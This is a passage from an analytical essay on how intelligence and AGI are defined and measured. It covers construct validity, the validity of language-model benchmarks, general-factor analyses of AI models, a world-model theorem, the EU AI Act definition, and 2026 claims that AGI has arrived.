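Boring's definition isn't empty, because people get different scores, and a clerk who adds up the marks wrongly can make a false claim about someone's intelligence. But the test itself can't be wrong. Suppose the answer key has a misprint and gives 13 as the sum of 7 and 5. A child who answers 12 loses a mark, and under a strict operational definition this child is less intelligent than one who answers 13. If the publisher corrects the key, the new test measures a different property, so it can't be a better measure of intelligence than the old one.

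The same problem arises with the *Flynn effect*, the rise in IQ scores over the twentieth century. Chen reports a rise of 5 to 25 points per generation and says many researchers think intelligence itself has grown less. Whether or not they are right, anyone who equates intelligence with the score can't state that view.

Boring meant his slogan only as a starting point. His method for extending it was correlation, which measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 to 1. If another ability correlated with test scores at 0.6, he took it to be about 60% intelligence and 40% some special ability. (Statisticians now usually square the correlation, which gives 36%.) He wouldn't accept a maze as an intelligence test for animals until someone had found such a correlation.

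Boring's defense of the tests shows the danger. When some competent army surgeons scored low, he concluded that they must have learned their profession relatively late, not that the test had missed something.

### Construct validity

Cronbach and Meehl wanted to separate the test from the concept so that evidence could count against either. They use *construct* to mean an attribute, such as anxiety, that researchers assume people have and expect to show up in test performance. *Construct validity* is how well a test measures the attribute it is said to measure.

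Nobody can observe the attribute directly, so researchers state how it should relate to other things and check whether it does. Cronbach and Meehl call the resulting system of laws a *nomological network*, and require at least some of the laws to involve observable things. In their example, a test correlates at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when someone tells them they have failed an exam. The test might measure anxiety or academic ambition. If it measures anxiety, scores should also correlate with how tense a student's friends think he is. If it measures ambition, scores should correlate with career aims. Cronbach and Meehl suppose that the correlation with friends' ratings is 0.45 and the correlations with career aims are negligible, which together favour the anxiety interpretation.

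They also imagine a psychologist who builds an intelligence test from seven parts. Vocabulary, arithmetic, general knowledge and spotting similarities all correlate with each other. Reaction time, dividing a line in half and telling two nearby touches apart don't correlate with anything. The psychologist concludes that intelligence is skill with words. Then a block puzzle, with instructions given entirely in mime, correlates strongly with the first four parts, so the psychologist has to change the account again. A strict reading of Boring's slogan would not have required either revision.

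When two tests that should agree don't, the result alone doesn't show whether the first test, the second test or the concept is at fault, so a stubborn researcher can keep blaming the tests. Cronbach and Meehl answer that nobody can maintain a claim through repeated failures, but they don't say how many failures are enough. Schimmack argues in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few psychologists follow Cronbach and Meehl's advice, and that the validity of many popular measures is therefore unknown.

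One of Cronbach and Meehl's checks is particularly relevant to AI. If coaching raises pupils' test scores and also improves their schoolwork, the test may well measure something intellectual, but if only the scores rise, it is a poor test. Similarly, when developers train a language model on questions like those in a benchmark, we can check whether it also improves at tasks outside the benchmark.

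### How well benchmarks meet the standard

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed how the makers of language-model benchmarks deal with construct validity. The review started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, published up to 2024. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and screening by a language model reduced them to 522. Twenty-nine experts read those and kept 445, each of which introduced a benchmark or substantially changed one.

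| What the reviewers looked for | Share |
|---|---|
| Papers that define what the benchmark measures | 78.2% |
| Definitions, among those given, that are contested | 47.8% |
| Papers with evidence for the benchmark's construct validity | 53.4% |
| Papers with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results | 16.0% |

These figures are approximate. Two reviewers reading the same paper agreed only moderately. The review also counts what authors reported, and a benchmark may be valid even if nobody argued that it was.

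The AIME, a math competition that benchmark makers borrow questions from, doesn't allow calculators, so its questions use numbers that are easy to work with. Bean and colleagues point out that a model's results on such questions wouldn't predict how it does with larger numbers. They recommend defining the ability precisely, sampling questions from the whole range the definition covers, and separately testing any other skills the questions require, such as producing a particular format.

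In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested whether benchmarks measure the concepts they are labelled with. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and analysed 48 of them, excluding those that barely separated the models or had formatting problems. If the labels are accurate, two reasoning benchmarks should rank the models more similarly than a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark do. Benchmarks with the same label often failed this test. Among the benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusing harmful requests, a shared scoring format predicted similar rankings better than a shared concept did.

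BBQ, a benchmark for social bias, produced model rankings closer to those of reasoning benchmarks than to those of other bias benchmarks. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to say who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model may pick John, but so may one that reasons badly. The results supported other labels. Benchmarks for refusing harmful requests and for wrongly refusing harmless ones gave clearly different rankings, as their designers intended. Desai and colleagues caution that weak agreement between safety benchmarks may mean only that a concept has several parts.

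### Do mental abilities go together?

The best-known prediction in intelligence research is that people who do well on one kind of mental test will tend to do well on others. Charles Spearman reported this pattern in 1904, and psychologists call it the *positive manifold*. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) describes it as robust across tests, populations and cultures.

The usual summary of its strength comes from *principal component analysis*, which looks for the single weighted sum of the scores that captures as much as possible of the differences between people. This sum typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the variance. Psychologists call it the general factor, or *g*. If *K* tests all correlate with each other at *r*, its share is

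share = (1 + (*K* − 1)*r*) / *K*.

If ten tests all correlate with each other at 0.4, their first principal component explains 46% of the total variance in standardized scores. If the tests didn't correlate at all, it would explain 10%, about what one test contributes.

People who were good with words might have been no better than average with shapes, or even worse if practice at one left less time for the other. Two unrelated groups of abilities would have refuted a single general factor of intelligence, even if the tests within each group agreed closely. The factor could also have changed completely with the choice of tests, but Krakauer reports correlations above 0.95 between the factors from different test batteries.

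The evidence is partly circular, because psychologists tend to drop tests that don't agree with the rest, as they did with reaction time in Binet's day. Dropping those tests would help to produce positive correlations, but it is less likely to explain why batteries that different people built independently give nearly the same factor.

Psychologists disagree much more about what the factor is. Spearman thought of it as mental energy, and Arthur Jensen as the speed or efficiency of the brain. If either was right, one thing in a person's head raises all the scores. Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that the correlations don't require a single cause. Suppose the mind has 100 small, unrelated abilities, and every test draws on 50 of them at random. Two tests will share about 25, so their scores will correlate at about 25/50 = 0.5. The analysis will find a strong general factor, although no general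 ability exists.

Another explanation, *mutualism*, is that abilities help each other develop. For instance, a child who reads well learns more from a mathematics book. On both accounts, the factor summarises a person's abilities without causing them, much as a price index summarises prices. So a definition of intelligence as the common cause of test performance might refer to nothing. A definition that refers only to the pattern in the scores avoids this risk but explains less.

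### The general factor in AI systems

Researchers have run the same analysis on AI, with models in place of people and benchmarks in place of tests. Krakauer found that one component accounted for 90% of the variance among 19 models on five benchmarks. Much of this could come from progress over time, since later models are better than early ones at everything. Epoch AI, a research group, gives the same warning about its own correlations. After Krakauer removed the trend, the component still accounted for 77% of the variance. In a larger sample, *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that a single factor accounts for 75% of the variance among 156 models on ten benchmarks.

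Epoch AI also found a median rank correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same subject category and 0.68 between those in different categories. Its *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* explains that if the abilities had been unrelated, a model's overall score would have predicted its individual scores badly, which would have counted against a single scale. Across 39 benchmarks, the overall score predicted them well. The main remaining pattern was named "Claudiness" after Anthropic's Claude models.

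In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) put the idea through more tests that it could fail. They used answers from more than 4,000 models on six benchmarks to compare six accounts of how the abilities behind those answers might be organised. They measured how well each account fitted the correlations and predicted answers they had held back.

| Account of the abilities | Misfit (lower is better) | Prediction of held-back answers (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) |
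|---|---|---|
| One for each benchmark, unrelated | 0.09 | 0.95 |
| A single general ability | 0.06 | 0.90 |
| One for each benchmark, all depending on a general one | 0.05 | 0.94 |
| One for each benchmark, correlated | 0.05 | 0.73 |
| A general one, plus a separate one for each benchmark | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| The same, with the separate ones correlated | 0.04 | 0.77 |

The last account fits best but predicts poorly, which suggests it is flexible enough to fit chance patterns in the data. Hardy and colleagues favour a general ability plus a separate one for each benchmark, though the version in which everything depends on the general ability does almost as well. All six accounts left some links between questions unexplained.

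The factor may also be weakening. Krakauer found that its share on four benchmarks fell from 92% among models from 2023 and early 2024 to 64% among those from late 2024 onwards, when models trained for long reasoning appeared. But the last group contains only four models. Krakauer also removed the general factor from the scores and found that the remainders were mostly negatively correlated, with an average of −0.24, which he takes as evidence of underlying specialisation. The average is weak evidence for this. The five benchmarks count almost equally towards the factor, so each model's five remainders add up to roughly zero, and that alone produces an average correlation of about −0.25. The pairs that still rose and fell together, such as competition mathematics and graduate-level science, are more informative.

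A strong general factor doesn't show that any of the models is intelligent. If a group of pocket calculators differed only in how flat their batteries were, those that failed more often at addition would also fail more often at division, and a single factor would explain nearly all the differences between them. The factor describes how a group varies, not how much any member can do. Among AI models, shared training data or size could produce the same pattern. Krakauer cites earlier work by Ilić and Gignac, who found a factor of about 66% in 591 models and preferred to call it achievement.

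### A theorem about competent agents

Carnap's requirement of fruitfulness also covers concepts that lead to theorems. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that any agent that can achieve many goals in one environment must have learned how that environment works. The ability to achieve many goals in one environment is close to Legg and Hutter's informal definition of intelligence.

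The assumptions are that the environment has a finite number of states and that the agent can get from any state to any other, sees the whole state, and has at least two actions. The probabilities that govern the environment never change. The agent doesn't act at random, and it accepts goals of up to *n* stages. For each goal, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best chance any agent could have.

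A *world model* here means an estimate of the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. Suppose pulling a lever opens a door with a probability that we don't know. We can find it out by giving the agent goals, without ever looking at the door:

1. Offer the agent a choice of two ways to succeed. It can press a red button first, and then the door must open at most *k* times in the next 100 pulls. Or it can press a blue button first, and then the door must open more than *k* times.
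2. Note which button it presses. A competent agent picks the option that is more likely to come true.
3. Repeat this for different values of *k*. If the real probability is 30%, the agent will press blue when *k* is 20 and red when *k* is 40, and will switch somewhere near 30.

An imperfect agent may choose either button when the two options are about equally likely, so the switch gives only an approximate answer. If the true probability is *P*, the error is at most

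√(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))).

For *P* = 0.3, δ = 0.1 and goals of up to 101 stages, this is about 7 percentage points. With up to 10,001 stages, it is about 0.7 points. Even an agent that fails much more often reveals an accurate model if its goals are long enough.

The assumptions matter because we couldn't ask for 100 pulls if the lever could break for good, and there would be no single number to find if the door's probability drifted. Long goals matter too. Richens and colleagues prove that if we know only that an agent is perfect at goals that must come true immediately after its first action, we can't learn anything about the probabilities from its policy.

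They also tried the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. These agents broke the assumptions because each failed completely at some goals. The recovered probabilities were still accurate on average, and became more accurate as the agents learned to handle longer goals. In *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, Cifuentes (2026) has since extended the theorem to agents that act at random and to those that see only part of their environment. He also proves that the theorem holds for agents that are competent at far fewer goals than the original statement requires.

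The theorem doesn't show that the agent uses the model to plan. A lookup table with the right action for every history and goal would meet the conditions too, and we could extract the probabilities from it in the same way. In that case, whoever or whatever filled in the table must have had the information.

No such theorem could hold for the input-output definition. An agent that always presses blue, whatever its goal, has an input-output mapping, but the mapping is the same whether the door opens 30% or 70% of the time, so nobody could recover the probability from it. A competent agent has to act differently in those two cases, and the proof depends on that difference.

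A definition of "model" can also be too broad. Richens and colleagues compare their result with the *good regulator theorem* of 1970, from which Conant and Ashby concluded that anything that controls a system well must be a model of it. Under strong assumptions, the theorem establishes only that the controller's actions don't involve chance. By that standard, a controller that does the same thing in every state counts as a model of its environment.

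## The checks applied to definitions in use

People who define intelligence more often leave a choice open, such as the concept, the goal or the boundary of the system, than deliberately include everything. Whoever applies the definition can then make that choice after seeing the results. The five definitions and claims below differ a lot in how much they leave open. The same questions apply to each: whether it excludes anything, whether someone fixes the reading and the goal in advance, whether it states the tasks, whether it matters how a system produces its behaviour, and what result would count against a statement made with it.

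### Generating more of the same

*On the Definition of Intelligence* (Kei-Sing Ng, July 2025) defines intelligence as the ability to take some examples of a concept and produce more examples of it. If someone shows ChatGPT frames in the style of the Japanese animation company Studio Ghibli, and judges can't tell its pictures from the originals, then by this definition it is intelligent with respect to that style. Intelligence is always relative to a concept here. Pigeons can't write code, but they count as intelligent at classifying images of breast tissue as cancerous or healthy, which they did with up to 95% accuracy after 15 to 30 days of training.

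The exact version uses *distinguishers*, which are tests that give each item a number from 0 to 1. A scoring rule, such as the average, turns the numbers for a set of items into one score. A system passes if, for every distinguisher, the scores of the given items and the generated items differ by no more than some tolerance.

Suppose the given items are 2, 8 and 14. One system continues with 4, 10 and 20, and another with 3, 7 and 50. If the concept is "even numbers", a natural distinguisher outputs 1 for an even number and 0 for an odd one. Its average output is 1 on both the given items and the first system's numbers, but 1/3 on the second system's. That difference of 2/3 exceeds a tolerance of 0.1, so the second system fails. The definition therefore rules out many systems once someone has fixed the concept and the distinguishers.

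If the judge may choose the concept and distinguishers afterwards, the second system passes too, because all its numbers are examples of "whole numbers up to 50". The judge can make any output pass by letting the concept be "anything on either list" and using a single distinguisher that gives 1 to the items on the lists and 0 to everything else. Both lists then score 1, so we learn nothing about a system from the fact that it is intelligent with respect to *some* concept.

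A source of random noise passes without such an artificial concept. The concept can be "noise", the sample given to the source can be static, and the distinguishers can be standard statistical tests, such as the share of 1s and how often neighbouring bits differ. If the samples are long enough, the tests will almost certainly find only negligible differences between them.

Ng answers this kind of worry by arguing that the choice of concept isn't arbitrary, because concepts that serve human needs become widespread and others don't. This rules out "anything on either list", which nobody needs, but not noise, since cryptographers buy devices that produce it. Ng also says that human needs are only one environment in which a concept can thrive. If so, it is hard to name a concept that couldn't thrive somewhere.

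Even when the concept is fixed in advance, a photocopier can meet the definition. It returns the items it receives, and every distinguisher gives a perfect copy the same number as the original, so the difference is zero whatever the concept, distinguishers or scoring rule. The formula does not require the generated items to be new, and Ng accepts that systems relying on memorisation can qualify. Ng adds that a more general intelligence would cover a wider range of concepts. By that standard, a photocopier would be about as general as possible for items that fit on paper.

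Stricter testing gives copying a greater advantage over producing new items. If a distinguisher outputs 1 for the given items and 0 for everything else, its output is the same for a copy as for the original, but differs as much as possible for a system whose items are all new. Ng's own example suggests requiring new items. In it, an intelligent system is shown a horse as a means of transport and might come up with a car. This requirement would exclude a photocopier but still allow the car.

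Ng calls the definition falsifiable because a system whose outputs keep departing from the concept shows low intelligence. That is true only if the concept, the distinguishers and the tolerance are all written down before the test, because without those choices no system can fail. Ng also acknowledges that distinguishers have their own margin of error, so they can't verify a performance more precise than they are.

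### Cells and tissues

Ng counts a species producing offspring as an expression of intelligence. The biologist Michael Levin also extends the word beyond whole animals, to cells and tissues, and he has experiments to support this. He takes his working definition from the psychologist William James, for whom intelligence meant reaching the same end by different means. James illustrated this in 1890 by comparing iron filings drawn to a magnet with Romeo drawn to Juliet. If a card covers the magnet, the filings press against the card and never move around it, whereas Romeo climbs over a wall that separates him from Juliet.

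Levin and his colleagues disturbed tadpoles' development so that their eyes, jaws and other facial organs were in the wrong places. As the tadpoles turned into frogs, the organs moved along unusual paths, and most of the frogs ended up with fairly normal faces. If each organ made only a fixed movement, the frogs' facial organs would have ended up in the wrong places too.

In *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere* (2022), Levin argues that attributing competence to such tissue is justified only if it improves prediction and control. His work on flatworms shows what he means by control. A piece cut from a flatworm normally regrows whatever is missing, but briefly disturbing the electrical communication between its cells can make it grow a head at each end. Cutting the two-headed worm again weeks later produces more two-headed worms, although their genes are unchanged. Levin describes this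 as rewriting the shape that the tissue aims for. He places systems on a scale according to the easiest way to change what they do. Someone has to rebuild a clock, but can reset a thermostat, train a dog and reason with a person.

The definition covers cells, tissues and thermostats, but it excludes James's iron filings. Even a scale that includes everything has content if different systems get different values, as they do for temperature. The critics' objection that the word applies to everything, and so no longer distinguishes anything, is therefore too strong as it stands.

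The charge has more force against loose uses of "different means". A ball released anywhere on the side of a bowl ends up at the bottom, by a different path from each starting point. If that were enough, almost anything that settles into a stable state would be intelligent. Levin's requirement about prediction excludes the ball, because saying that it wants to reach the bottom predicts nothing we couldn't already predict from gravity and friction. Levin applies to tissue, rather than triangles, the same comparison between goals and mechanisms that Orseau and colleagues turned into a calculation.

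It also matters whether the biologist names the goal before or after the experiment. Everyone knew what a normal frog's face looks like before the tadpole experiment, so the organs could have failed to produce one. If the faces had stayed scrambled, a judge who was free to choose the goal afterward could have said that scrambled faces were the tissue's goal.

Levin's standard therefore makes a particular claim refutable. If biologists found a simple chemical rule that was just as good for predicting and controlling the organs' movements, talk of competence would no longer be justified. A general claim that all cells are intelligent can't be refuted this way. Levin's approach also has no common list of tasks, so it doesn't help much in deciding whether a flatworm's tissue is more intelligent than a frog's.

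### "AI system" in European law

The EU's AI Act regulates AI products, so it has to specify which software it covers. SCL's *European Commission publishes draft guidelines on AI system definition* reproduces the Act's definition, in Article 3(1). An ordinary thermostat would meet most of the criteria in that definition.

| What the definition requires | An ordinary thermostat |
|---|---|
| "A machine-based system" | Qualifies |
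| Designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy | Qualifies, since it switches the heating without asking anyone |
| "May exhibit adaptiveness after deployment" | Qualifies, because "may" makes this optional |
| Has "explicit or implicit objectives" | Qualifies, with 20 °C as its objective |
| Produces outputs such as decisions that can influence physical or virtual environments | Qualifies |
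| "Infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" | Depends on what "infers" means |

In a loose sense, a thermostat infers from a low temperature that the heating should be on. If the Act used "infer" that way, nearly all software would be an AI system. But its preamble says the definition shouldn't cover systems that only execute rules written entirely by people, and it names machine learning and reasoning from encoded knowledge as techniques that make inference possible.

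The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) go into more detail. The Commission published them in draft in February 2025, and the European Commission issued the final version that July. Privacy World's *Understanding the Scope of Artificial Intelligence (AI) System Definition* (2025) lists some of the software they leave out:

- spreadsheets, databases and other tools that carry out predefined instructions
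- chess programs based only on *minimax*, a method that searches through possible moves and replies
- forecasts that use basic statistics, such as predicting next month's sales from the average of earlier months.

The chess example shows that how a system produces its behaviour matters here. A minimax program may beat nearly every human player and still not be an AI system, while a program that learned chess from examples is one even if it plays badly. Likewise, a hand-wired majority circuit and a small neural network trained to do the same job give the same output for every input, but only the network is plausibly an AI system, so inspectors would have to find out how each device was built.

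The boundary is vague in places. A program also works out an average from data, and it isn't obvious why fitting one number doesn't count as inference while fitting a thousand does. According to Privacy World, the guidelines exclude simple predictors because they lack "complex pattern recognition or inference", but this doesn't settle how complex the inference must be. The definition still has clear cases on both sides. For example, a company that says its product isn't an AI system would be proved wrong if inspectors found a large trained network inside it.

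As SCL notes, the guidelines aren't binding, and the Commission plans to update them as new cases arise. The Act changed in July 2026. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) describes later deadlines for high-risk systems, new prohibitions, a wider legal basis for using personal data to detect bias, and a larger role in enforcement for the EU's AI Office. The European Parliament also reports a narrower definition of "safety component". None of these changes alters the test for what counts as an AI system.

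Article 3(1) defines a category of regulated product, which lawmakers may stipulate however they like. The definition succeeds if it covers the products they want to regulate, so leaving out dogs and surgeons is not a flaw. For the same reason, a program's legal status as an AI system does not show that it is intelligent. A filter that has learned to recognise spam would also meet the definition.

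### Ten abilities at ten per cent each

*Artificial general intelligence*, or AGI, usually means a machine with something like the breadth of human intelligence. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines it as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. The paper takes its list of ten abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists derived from a century of results on human mental tests. Each ability is worth 10% of the score, and a score of 100% is AGI.

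| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

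OpenAI has since released much stronger models, but in August 2026 the website where Hendrycks and colleagues present the definition still listed scores only for these two.

This definition clearly excludes something, and it states its tasks in unusual detail. For example, to test long-term storage, a tester might ask a system to repeat an address from earlier in the day or to summarise the end of a novel draft it read yesterday. Hendrycks and colleagues specify the tasks but not a fixed set of questions, so that testers can use the best questions available and developers gain less from training on particular ones. As a result, two testers may reach different totals.

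Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, grades several kinds of AGI definition on whether they could settle a public dispute, starting from the rule that a definition that "cannot be failed cannot be passed". The definition based on adapted human tests gets the top grade for being testable, requiring breadth and naming a precise standard of comparison. It gets a middling grade for stability because testers can choose how to adapt the tests to machines and how to weight the results. Aguilera Briones also points out that a century of work with people doesn't establish that the adapted tests measure the same abilities in a machine, which is a question of construct validity.

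Developers often make up for a model's lack of long-term memory by putting all the earlier material back into its input, and for its unreliable recall by letting it search the web. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" and argue that they hide the underlying weakness. In their scoring, long-term storage is worth 10 points and avoiding made-up facts is worth 4, and GPT-5 got none of those 14. A tester who counted the workarounds as part of the system could raise its total from 57 to as much as 71 without changing the model.

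### Objections to the weights

Hendrycks and colleagues weight the ten scores equally to reward breadth, and say that other weights could be reasonable. They recommend reporting all ten scores because the total can mislead. A system with full marks for everything except storing memories would score 90% and still have a form of amnesia.

Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects that weighting abilities equally is itself a strong claim about what matters. A slow system can still learn and reason, but one that can't retain anything lacks something essential. He proposes weighting each ability by how central it is, using both the human test results and an argument about which abilities depend on which. His illustrative weights range from 14% for reasoning to 6% for speed.

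These weights don't solve the problem he starts from. Storing memories counts for only 7% of the total, less than under equal weighting, so a system with no long-term memory could now score 93%. GPT-5's total rises from 57% to 64%.

Changing how the scores combine has a larger effect. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects to the ordinary average because it lets strength in one ability make up for the complete absence of another. The paper uses *generalised means*, a family of averages that differ in how heavily they penalise uneven scores. One averages the square roots of the scores and squares the result. A harsher one, the geometric mean, multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, so a single zero makes the overall score zero.

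| How the ten scores combine | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Most a system can get without storing memories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average with equal weights | 27% | 57% | 90% |
| Average with Reynolds's illustrative weights | 30% | 64% | 93% |
| Average of the square roots, squared | 15% | 49% | 81% |
| Geometric mean | 0% | 0% | 0% |

*Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, a version of the proposal posted online, combines a range of such means and scores GPT-5 at about 24%, compared with an ordinary average of 58%.

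The weights don't affect whether a system is AGI, because a system with full marks scores 100% in every row of the table. They do affect statements such as "GPT-5 is more than halfway there", which is true in the first two rows and false in the others. Anyone making such a statement should say how the scores were combined.

Reynolds also objects that the tests are run only once. If a model scores 70% on reasoning today and 30% on similar problems tomorrow, it is unclear which score should count. One of his remedies is to retest the model under changed conditions and correlate the old and new profiles. This would catch a model whose strengths and weaknesses switched, but it would miss one whose scores all fell by half, because the correlation would still be perfect.

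Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) argue in *Unsocial Intelligence* that privileging mental tasks over physical ones is a value judgement, and that people should make such judgements openly instead of presenting them as technical. Hendrycks and colleagues leave motor skills and touch off their list of abilities, so a carpenter's dexterity does not count. They acknowledge the omission and explain that they want to measure the mind, not the body it controls.

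Because the definition has a threshold, people can use it to make predictions that may fail. Adam Khoja, who helped develop the definition, did so in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025), which discusses what was still missing. He gave a 50% chance that some system would score at least 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. Because the abilities are weighted equally, a system can't reach 95% without getting at least half marks for each one, including long-term memory.

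### "AGI has arrived"

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. Its president, Greg Brockman, spoke of the beginning of "the AGI era" and said that for him personally, "I do think we're there." Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia said AGI had arrived. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither specified a definition, a test or a threshold. OpenAI's 2018 charter defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, but Brockman didn't refer to it in that remark.

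The AGI Society, a research association, therefore compared Astra with tests that other people had proposed. Some results were very strong. Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests how well a model operates a computer. It scored 41.4% on AutomationBench. Several tests had no results for Astra. For Turing's imitation game, for example, the society could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models. The AI researchers Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage had listed ten very different tasks and said that completing eight would be strong evidence of generality, a kind of threshold that the September statements lacked.

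The most instructive result came from ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. A player has to work out the goal and the rules by exploring, then win in few moves. ARC Prize reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that Astra scored 62.7% in one set-up and 99.9% in another.

The set-ups differed in what Astra could carry over from one move to the next. In ARC Prize's standard *harness*, the software that connects a model to the games, a model keeps only the notes it chooses to write down. The other harness also preserved the model's hidden reasoning and condensed long histories. The best scores came from different settings for how much the model reasons, but with the setting at "high" in both harnesses, Astra still scored 54.8% in the standard one and 99.9% in the other. The setting hardly mattered in the second harness, where every score was above 96%.

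OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had described the same effect in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness at the time discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. Once a record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. Keeping the reasoning and summarising the record raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in the higher figure, but ARC Prize later found the same kind of difference when it tested Astra.

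Suppose someone had defined AGI as scoring 90% on ARC-AGI-3. Astra would meet the definition in one harness and fail it in the other. Studying the games further wouldn't settle which result counts, because "Astra" could mean the model with only its own notes or the model together with the memory its developer built for it. ARC Prize says the harnesses measure different things. The standard one compares models under identical conditions and makes deciding what to write down part of the challenge. The other shows what a model can do with the features its developer designed for it. Either choice is reasonable, but a judge has to make it before seeing the scores, just like the choice of which voltage counts as 1.

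ARC Prize tried a third arrangement, in which Astra could write and run its own code. For a maze game with guards, it wrote separate programs to navigate, fight and predict patrols. ARC Prize attributes the result to the model and its tools together, because the human players had no such help.

The same issue arises on a larger scale. Within days of the September statements, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. According to OpenAI, an internal model more capable than Astra produced the proof, and Astra was then used to formalise and verify it. Outside experts had not yet scrutinised the proof when the AGI Society wrote. The AGI Society points out that abilities spread across several systems aren't necessarily abilities of any one of them. The claim that OpenAI's systems together amount to AGI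 is different from the claim that Astra alone does.

ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, which is close to Chollet's view of intelligence. On 96% of the levels, Astra needed fewer moves than the median person who completed them. ARC Prize calls this a major milestone but doesn't claim that Astra is AGI, because the games have fixed rules and clear goals and the real world often doesn't. It had said the same when it launched the benchmark, so it didn't move the threshold after seeing the result. Still, it builds a harder benchmark whenever models master the last one. If mastering a benchmark never shows that a system is AGI, people who say "this isn't AGI yet" should also say what would prove them wrong. ARC Prize's definition suggests that they would be wrong if nobody could find a skill that people still acquire more efficiently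 than the system does.

Other people did attach a definition to their verdicts. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* judged Astra by a definition that the consultancy had published 13 months earlier, and a definition should come before the verdict. The first of the definition's four stages requires a system to be effective "within a specific domain and under close supervision". The claim could have proved false, but a good deal of specialised software also meets that requirement, so it is hard to see what "general" still means.

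Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, thinks that AGI came years before Astra, and he and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that it was already here. In Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, he separates how general a system is from how good it is. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were barely articulate but general, because people could ask them to do an open-ended range of things they hadn't been trained to do. This position isn't empty, since it excludes calculators and chess engines, and a model that failed at everything outside its training would count against it. But it sets a low bar. Someone who accepts it and hears that a system is AGI learns that the system attempts many kinds of task, but very little about how well it does them.

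Musser also spoke to two researchers who disagree. Joscha Bach expects a truly intelligent system to learn better than people do from far less reading, which is a condition on how the system got its abilities. Ben Goertzel uses Astra and says it works faster than he does but lacks a creative spark and does nothing he couldn't do himself. The three would disagree about Astra even if they had the same information and accepted every test result, because they apply the word "intelligent" differently.

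In June 2026 the AI researcher Irving observed that a term can be clear from afar and unclear close up. That is a fair defence of using "AGI" without a definition for many years, since nobody needed an exact threshold to see that Deep Blue, which could only play chess, fell short. It also explains why the word can cause so much trouble now without being empty. Once a system does better than most people at some things and worse at others, people who used to agree on every case find that they had different thresholds in mind. Huang and Brockman may each have had a sensible one. But by the time they used the word, listeners could no longer work out from ordinary usage what a speaker was claiming, and without a stated threshold no result could show that either of them was wrong.

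| Definition or claim | Does it exclude anything? | Are the reading and goal fixed in advance? | Are the tasks stated? | Does it matter how the behaviour arises? | What would count against a statement made with it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generating more of a concept | Only once someone fixes the concept | No | No, the judge picks the concept | No, copying passes | Outputs that distinguishers chosen beforehand can tell apart |
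| Levin's competence of cells and tissues | Yes, such as iron filings | Yes in the tadpole experiment, not in general | Case by case | Partly, since goals must predict better than a mechanism does | An equally useful explanation without goals |
| "AI system" in the AI Act | Yes, through "infers" | Mostly, with help from non-binding guidelines | Not needed for a product category | Yes | Finding out how the product was built |
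| Ten abilities at 10% each | Yes | Mostly, but testers have discretion | Yes, with weights | Yes, workarounds don't count | Failure at the listed tasks |
| "AGI has arrived" (Huang, Brockman) | Unclear | No | No | Not stated | Nothing they named |
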